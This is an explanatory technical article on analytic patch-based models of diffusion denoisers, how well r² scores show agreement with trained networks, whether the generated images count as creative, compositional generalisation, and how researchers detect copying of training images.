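| Dataset | Full training set, seconds | GoldDiff, seconds | Full training set, r² | GoldDiff, r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| CelebA-HQ | 6.0 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AFHQ | 24.9 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
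| ImageNet-1K | 110.8 | 2.6 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The speed-up is 71-fold on AFHQ and about 42-fold on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million photographs, here reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and this was the first test of an analytic denoiser on the full dataset. The comparison network for ImageNet was one of Karras and colleagues' designs, while the other three rows use a UNet without attention. With 100 steps, the r² on ImageNet rose to 0.51, and to 0.58 when the network and the formula both received the image's class.

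The method's computation still grows with the dataset, contrary to what Shang and colleagues suggest, because it processes a small version of every training image and its groups are fixed fractions of the total. If the time grows in proportion to the number of images, each step would take more than half an hour for a billion images of this size.

GoldDiff changes the result as well as speeding up the computation. Its selected images must resemble the noisy image as a whole, whereas a local formula can take patches from any training image. This may be why its r² is slightly higher. Another reason is numerical. According to Shang and colleagues, the original code for the masks averages the posterior weights between batches of training images, which flattens the weights and blurs the output. When they computed the weights correctly over each whole ImageNet class, r² after 100 steps fell from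 0.52 to 0.41. The images became collages of mismatched patches, and human hands from the training photographs appeared in pictures of tench, a kind of fish. Part of the original formula's agreement with networks therefore came from this averaging.

### Other kinds of data and other tasks

Similar formulas apply beyond ordinary image generation. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* covers images whose pixels can take only K different values. The noise leaves each pixel alone with probability α and otherwise replaces it with a random value. A training patch that differs from the noisy patch in h pixels gets a weight proportional to

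exp(−βh), with β = ln(1 + αK/(1 − α))

This formula replaces the squared distance with a count of mismatches. On CIFAR-10 with eight values per pixel, its most probable value agreed with that of a trained convolutional network for 92% of predictions with 3 × 3 patches, but for only 82% with 7 × 7 patches. The patch size here came from the network's architecture and did not have to be estimated from the outputs. Agreement fell because larger patches often have no close match in the training data. The 5,000 training images contain about five million patches, while there are 134 million possible 3 × 3 patches and about 10⁴⁴ possible 7 × 7 ones.

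*An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* extends the equivariant local formula to convolutional networks that remove noise or blur, fill in missing regions, or reconstruct magnetic resonance scans. The formula matched the outputs of three kinds of network with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 decibels or more, which means a typical difference of at most about 0.06 for pixel values between 0 and 1. These networks produce their answer in one pass, so small errors cannot build up over many steps as they do in generation.

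*Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (Qiu, Kutulakos and Lindell, 2026) uses a patch formula to replace a network rather than predict one. It takes all the patches of a single picture as the dataset and generates new pictures with similar patches, working from coarse to fine to preserve the overall layout. On a version of the Fréchet inception distance for single images, the formula scored 0.29, compared with 0.31 to 0.51 for three diffusion models that each needed hours of training on the picture. The scores varied widely between pictures, so the result shows similar quality rather than a clear advantage.

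### What a high r² means

In June 2025, Quanta Magazine described Kamb and Ganguli's result as a match with "an average accuracy of 90%". That figure is an r², which is one minus the ratio of the squared error between the analytic model's image and the network's to the variation within the network's image. It is not the share of pixels that are correct. At an r² of 0.90, the typical error is √0.1, or 32%, of the standard deviation of the pixel values. For images with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the error is about 0.16 per pixel. It rises to 0.24 at an r² of 0.77 and 0.35 at an r² of 0.5.

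These values are still far better than chance. A blank image with the same average shade as the network's image scores 0. An unrelated image with the same average and variation scores about −1, because its squared error is twice the variation. A median of 0.77 on photographs as varied as CIFAR-10's therefore shows that the formula and the network turn the same starting noise into related images.

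But two images can have a high r² without containing the same object, because most of the variation in a photograph comes from broad areas of light and colour, and much less from edges and textures. For an idealised image 32 pixels wide whose power falls as 1/k², where k is the spatial frequency, a correct version with only 8 × 8 pixels of detail would score about 0.6, and one with 16 × 16 would score about 0.8. The Wiener filter scores 0.72 on CIFAR-10 even though the images it produces have no sharp edges.

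The measure also penalises detail in the wrong place more than missing detail. If a network's image has a sharp edge and the formula puts an equally sharp edge two pixels away, the formula is wrong in both places, and its total error is larger than that of a smooth blur across the same area. This may be why the correctly computed masks scored lower on ImageNet than the blurred ones.

The ranking of the formulas can depend on the measure. On CIFAR-10, the Wiener filter has a higher r² than PSPC-Flex (0.72 against 0.67) but also a higher mean squared error (0.055 against 0.042). This could happen if Niedoba and colleagues computed r² for each image and then averaged, because r² divides the squared error by the image's variation, so errors on plain images would count more.

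An r² is therefore most informative alongside the values for the exact denoiser, the Wiener filter and a second trained network on the same images. Kamb and Ganguli originally used the exact denoiser as their baseline, so their comparison does not show how much of the 0.90 the covariance alone would have explained. Their stronger evidence is that the formula reproduced particular mistakes, such as a third trouser leg. Computing r² separately for coarse and fine patterns would also make the numerical comparison more demanding.

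### Large text-to-image models

No published study appears to have tested an analytic denoiser against a large text-to-image model. The largest test so far used small ImageNet-1K images and models conditioned on at most a class label. Text-to-image models are trained on far larger collections, and many work in a compressed latent space. Most prompts match no caption exactly, so a formula would also need a rule for weighting training images whose captions only partly fit the prompt.

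There is some indirect evidence about whether such models work locally. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) replaced every self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion with a version restricted to a window of 13 × 13 positions, and the model still generated coherent, high-quality images. However, Stable Diffusion's UNet shrinks the image internally, and at its coarsest levels a window of this size covers most or all of it. Information can also spread between windows through successive layers. The modified model could therefore still combine information from the whole picture, so the result does not show that a patch formula would predict its images.

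## Whether the new images count as creative

Papers on diffusion models use "creativity" in a technical sense. Kamb and Ganguli use it for sensible images that lie far from the training data. Levine and Weiss similarly use it for highly realistic images that differ from the training data. Both definitions concern only the images, not how a system made them. Neither requires variety, so a model that generated the same excellent new face every time would meet both.

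### Boden's three kinds of creativity

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, where ideas include pictures and value can mean beauty, usefulness or interest. An idea has psychological novelty if it is new to whoever produced it, and historical novelty if nobody has had it before. Comparing a generated image with the training set tests something like psychological novelty, with the training set standing in for past experience. It can't establish historical novelty, because a matching picture may exist elsewhere.

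Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as a collage does. Exploratory creativity produces new works within a style. The style's rules define a space of possibilities, much as grammar defines the possible sentences of English. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring when chemists thought organic molecules were strings.

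A patch mosaic best fits Boden's combinational kind of creativity, and Kamb and Ganguli call it "combinatorial creativity". But Boden argues that computers can produce new combinations endlessly, and that making most of them valuable is hard and takes a rich knowledge of the world. The patch rule contains no such knowledge. It allows millions of striped images from one black and one white training image, and none of them is better than another.

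The patch rule also defines a space of images, and the sampler generates unseen members of it, which resembles exploration. However, this space is much broader than the style of the training images. For example, it includes trousers with three legs, which do not fit that style. To explore the style itself, a network must also learn how distant parts of an image fit together.

The sampler never changes its own rules, so mosaics are not transformational by the 2009 definition. However, according to *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025), Boden later counted self-organisation, in which stable structures emerge from many interacting parts, as transformational. Mosaics form in roughly this way, but the structures that emerge follow fixed rules.

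### Is novelty a failure of denoising?

Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025) attributes the creativity of diffusion models to technical imperfections in denoising. It quotes Giulio Biroli: "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize". This is true if working perfectly means minimising the loss on a finite training set. But developers want new images from the population, and a network that learned the population score exactly would generate them. A network that doesn't exactly match the training set's score may therefore be closer to the population score.

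The dataset of two one-pixel images, +1 and −1, shows how this can happen. Suppose the two values came from a Gaussian population with mean 0 and variance 1. The Wiener filter is then the best possible denoiser for the population. At σ = 0.2, the expected squared errors are:

| Denoiser | On the two training examples | On new values from the population |
|---|---|---|
| Exact denoiser | 0.000001 | 0.40 |
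| Wiener filter | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The Wiener filter has a far higher training loss, but its error on new values is less than a tenth of the exact denoiser's. If the population instead contains only +1 and −1, the exact denoiser is correct and the Wiener filter generates impossible values such as 0.13. Whether departing from the exact score is a success therefore depends on the population, which can't be determined from the two training examples.

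With images, researchers can test a network on examples it hasn't seen. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' face networks passed this test, and networks trained separately generated nearly the same plausible faces. In this case, the reply to the imperfection claim is convincing.

A diffusion model that sees each training example only once could produce novel outputs even if it minimised its loss perfectly. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, trained a text model this way on about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each training step uses a fresh sample from the population, so the average loss is the loss over the whole population. Minimising it perfectly would give the population score.

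The reply does not cover every departure from the exact score. Levine and Weiss's UNet with two pooling layers avoided copying but generated distorted faces. Even with unlimited data, a strictly local denoiser would reach only the best local approximation to the population score, so it could still generate trousers with a third leg. The imperfection claim correctly explains why such networks don't copy, but not why some of them produce good images.

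### Learning the rules behind new combinations

Favero and colleagues studied how many examples a network needs before it can combine parts correctly. They used the kind of artificial grammar described earlier, in which rules expand one hidden symbol into a string, level by level. If each level has v symbols and each symbol has m possible rules, learning the rules up to level ℓ takes about

v · m^(ℓ+1) examples

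The formula comes from comparing a correlation with its sampling error. The correlation that reveals the rules at level ℓ has a typical size of 1/√(v³m^(ℓ+2)), and estimating it from P examples gives a sampling error of about 1/√(v²mP). The correlation becomes detectable when the two are equal, at P = v · m^(ℓ+1).

For the same three-level grammar, with 16 symbols and four rules per symbol, this gives 4,096 training examples. Adding a fourth level raises that number to 16,384, but the number of valid strings grows from 262,144 to about 17 billion, so a network could learn to generate all of them after seeing about one in a million.

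Favero and colleagues argue that networks do this by grouping short sequences that appear in similar contexts. Once a network treats these sequences as interchangeable, it can detect the rules of the next level. In experiments, UNets first generated strings that followed the lowest-level rules and needed more data to follow the higher-level ones. The number of examples needed grew with m, as the formula predicts.

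The network learns a style's rules and produces unseen works that obey them, which is close to exploratory creativity. It also resembles what linguists call creativity, which *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes as producing endless well-formed expressions from finite rules. The test favours the network, though, because every combination the rules allow is equally valid.

Models trained on text or photographs showed a similar progression. After training on about a billion tokens, Favero and colleagues' text model formed plausible phrases but not coherent sentences. After 10 billion, longer passages held together, although their meaning still drifted. A UNet with attention, trained on ImageNet, generated object-like parts before consistent scenes.

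### When locality helps composition

In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) tested whether networks could generate more objects than any training image contained. The training images were computer-generated scenes with one to three objects, and the networks received the objects' positions as instructions. Bradley recorded the largest number of objects a network could generate before it failed every time.

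| How the network received positions | Largest number of objects |
|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 7 |
| Grid marking one object per training image | 2 |
| List of all positions | 3 |
| Grid marking one object, with enforced locality | 9 |
| List of all positions, with enforced locality | 9 |

The first three networks had the same architecture and training images. In the last two, Bradley changed the architecture so that each pixel depended only on nearby pixels and nearby instructions.

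If each object occupies its own region and the regions are independent, the probability of the image is the product of the probabilities of its regions. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score at a pixel depends only on the pixel's region and the instruction for that region. A network that has learned to draw one object from one instruction can therefore draw nine objects by repeating the task in each region.

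Large text-to-image models don't seem to work this simply. Bradley found that in SDXL, each word of a prompt had nearly the same influence at different places in the image. The model rarely put three animals where the prompt asked for them. SDXL might instead combine concepts such as "cat" and "watercolour" in its hidden layers. Bradley found that concepts from the same category changed these layers in more similar ways than concepts from different categories, with a ratio between 1.4 and 1.6. This is weak evidence that SDXL combines concepts there, because the ratio was 1.42 for plain pixels.

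### Beyond the training range

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion transformers on simple shapes, then asked them for sizes, positions, angles and numbers of objects that were absent from training. Because the researchers had generated the training images themselves, they knew which values were new. The models were 100% accurate on training values for all four properties.

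| Property | Training range | Accuracy on new values within the range | Accuracy outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (radius) | 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | Central square, 36 pixels wide | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | Not applicable | 52.5% |

The networks could draw circles with a radius of up to 24 pixels, but failed at 27 pixels and above. Their success with rotation depended heavily on the random starting weights. Four of ten networks handled every angle, while three failed badly near 0°, the angle farthest from the training range. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not reliably improve results on any of the four properties.

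Sethi and colleagues had more success with new combinations of familiar values. When the training set contained three quarters of the 32 pairings of shape and colour, the networks drew all the remaining pairings correctly. For a fixed number of images, more distinct pairings helped, but more images of each pairing did not. Pairings of shape and count were an exception. The networks got the shape right only 10% of the time, even after training on three quarters of these pairings.

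These results are compatible with Bradley's scenes of seven to nine objects, because Bradley's networks received a position for each object, which divides the scene into familiar local tasks, while Sethi and colleagues' networks received only a number.

The experiments used small networks and artificial images. When Sethi and colleagues tested eight pretrained text-to-image models, none followed requests for a particular size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time.

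The goal of matching the population also partly explains weak extrapolation. If a population contains no circles wider than 40 pixels, a model with the exact population score will never generate one. The reply to the imperfection claim therefore holds for new combinations and exploration within a style, but not for transformational creativity, which requires leaving the population.

Exploring within a style can be difficult too. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) reports that text-to-image models recombine simple concepts well but struggle with tasks such as inventing a believable new animal species, even when the prompt is reworded.

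### New maps for cosmology

For scientific data, researchers can test value as well as novelty. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, Pan and Kern (2026) trained networks on simulated maps of hydrogen in the universe. Cosmologists would like to use such networks in place of simulations that take a lot of computation when they estimate quantities like the amount of matter in the universe.

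Pan and Kern used their networks to generate maps of 32 simulated universes held out of training. A separate program estimated the amount of matter in each universe from 64 generated maps. Pan and Kern then counted the universes for which the true amount fell within the central 68% of the estimates. The ideal count is about 22 of the 32, and maps taken directly from the simulations gave 27.

| Training maps | Generated maps | True value within the central 68% |
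|---|---|---|
| 64 | Near-copies | 9 of 32 |
| 1,024 | New but inaccurate | 15 of 32 |
| 4,096 | New and more accurate | 25 of 32 |
| 32,768 | New and more accurate | 24 of 32 |

With 64 training maps, the generated maps looked right and had the correct average statistics. But the 64 maps generated for each universe were almost identical, so the estimates varied too little and gave false confidence. With 1,024 training maps, the copies disappeared, but the generated maps lacked about a third of the large-scale variation. They would still have passed a test that checked only for copying. The study shows that a network can stop copying before its output becomes useful, although it covers only one set of simulations and one physical quantity.

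### How people rate the images

Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, compared people's drawings with those of a diffusion model. They showed abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people, who imagined pictures based on the shapes and drew some of them. They then gave the same shapes to a version of SDXL fine-tuned on these drawings, with a basic prompt for a child's monochrome drawing. In one condition, the prompt also included an idea from a human participant, such as "whale".

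The 255 raters did not know where the drawings came from. Each scored 120 of the 1,000 drawings for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity, on scales from 1 to 7. On a combined creativity score, the artists scored 0.42 higher than the non-artists, 0.51 higher than the model with human ideas, and 0.97 higher than the model without them. The difference between the non-artists and the model with human ideas was not statistically significant.

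Adding a human idea thus closed nearly half of the gap between the model and the artists. But the basic prompt included neither a subject nor a request for originality, so it was a weak test of what the model could do. The raters also never saw the training images, so their scores are better evidence of the drawings' value than of their novelty.

Rondini and colleagues repeated the ratings with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Its ratings showed no significant overall difference between human and AI drawings, so they could not have replaced human ratings.

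Judging images one at a time can also hide a lack of variety. Schonauer (2026), in *State of the Art*, describes a study in which image generators left to exchange outputs with other AI models settled on a few visual motifs. Each image could pass a test for copying even as the collection became repetitive.

### Copying by deployed models

Early evidence that deployed models copy training images came from Stable Diffusion. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*, Somepalli (2023) used image retrieval to match the model's outputs to training images and found copies for a range of prompts. The same year, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues selected captions of heavily duplicated training images and generated 500 images from each (described in *Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). They recovered over a hundred training images almost exactly. In Vice's *AI Spits Out Exact Copies of Training Images*, co-author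 Eric Wallace called this an undercount because it left out looser copies.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts that Carlini and colleagues also recovered 1,280 CIFAR-10 images from models that take no prompt. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, found no copies among 10,000 images from a network trained on all of CIFAR-10. Finding none in a sample of that size is still compatible with a copy rate of about 0.03%, or 300 per million images.

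Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying, but duplication is not the only cause. Later work found copying much more common in models that take text prompts than in those that don't. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) explains that a memorised prompt steers generation towards the training image associated with it.

Recent work also suggests that most new images have no identifiable source. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes "attribution decay", in which the link between an output and particular training data disappears in models trained on large datasets. The researchers, Dai and Gifford (named in Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds*, 2026), trained a model on public-domain art by 744 artists. They compared one of its images with the versions it would have produced if each artist's work in turn had been left out of training. Kadkhodaie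 and colleagues' results also suggest that new images lack an identifiable source. Two of their networks generated the same face after training on separate sets of photographs, so no single photograph can be essential to it.

This does not rule out copying. As Kaptur points out in *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, removing one file from a training set has little effect if other reproductions of the same picture remain. The study's largest training set had 162,770 images, compared with around a billion for commercial models.

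It is also unclear how often the newest generators copy their training images. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, published in November 2026, still tests its method for reducing copying on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, which date from 2022.

### What counts as a copy

The amount of copying that researchers find also depends on how they measure it. Under the one-third test, an image counts as a copy if it is less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from its second nearest. A small change to an image can therefore change the result. In the earlier example, the training set is one black image and one white image, each 32 pixels wide. A black image with a white stripe three pixels wide is 0.32 times as far from the black training image as from the white one, so it counts as a copy. Widening the stripe to four pixels raises the ratio to 0.38, and the image counts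 as new.

Pixel distances also miss shifted copies. Shifting a detailed image by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values, although a person would recognise it at once. Many studies therefore use Self-Supervised Copy Detection (SSCD), the measure Zhang and colleagues used for their similarity scores. SSCD uses a neural network to summarise each image as a list of numbers and compares the lists. *SolidMark* (2025) recommends SSCD for models trained on large collections of natural images, but advises researchers to check samples by hand, especially for smaller or specialised datasets.

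SSCD can also miss details. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) finds that a single summary of the whole image can miss fine differences in layout or style. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) notes that SSCD was trained on natural images and may overlook subtle structures that matter in medical scans.

Researchers must also choose how to judge copying from the similarity scores. Some report the 95th percentile, which can miss rare copying. If 2% of a model's outputs are exact copies, the 95th percentile falls among the other 98% and may be too low to suggest copying.

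Whether an image looks copied also depends on the size of the regions compared. A patch mosaic can be far from every training image as a whole, even though each of its small patches closely matches a training patch. Comparing 3 × 3 patches would make most mosaics look copied, but also many real photographs, because small pieces of sky or cloth look alike.

Pan and Kern base their cutoff for copying on the similarity between training maps instead of choosing it arbitrarily. They measure how similar each training map is to its nearest neighbour in the training set. A generated map counts as a copy if it is more similar to its closest training map than 95% of training maps are to their nearest neighbours. The cutoff therefore adapts to how varied the data are, although 5% of the training maps would also count as copies.
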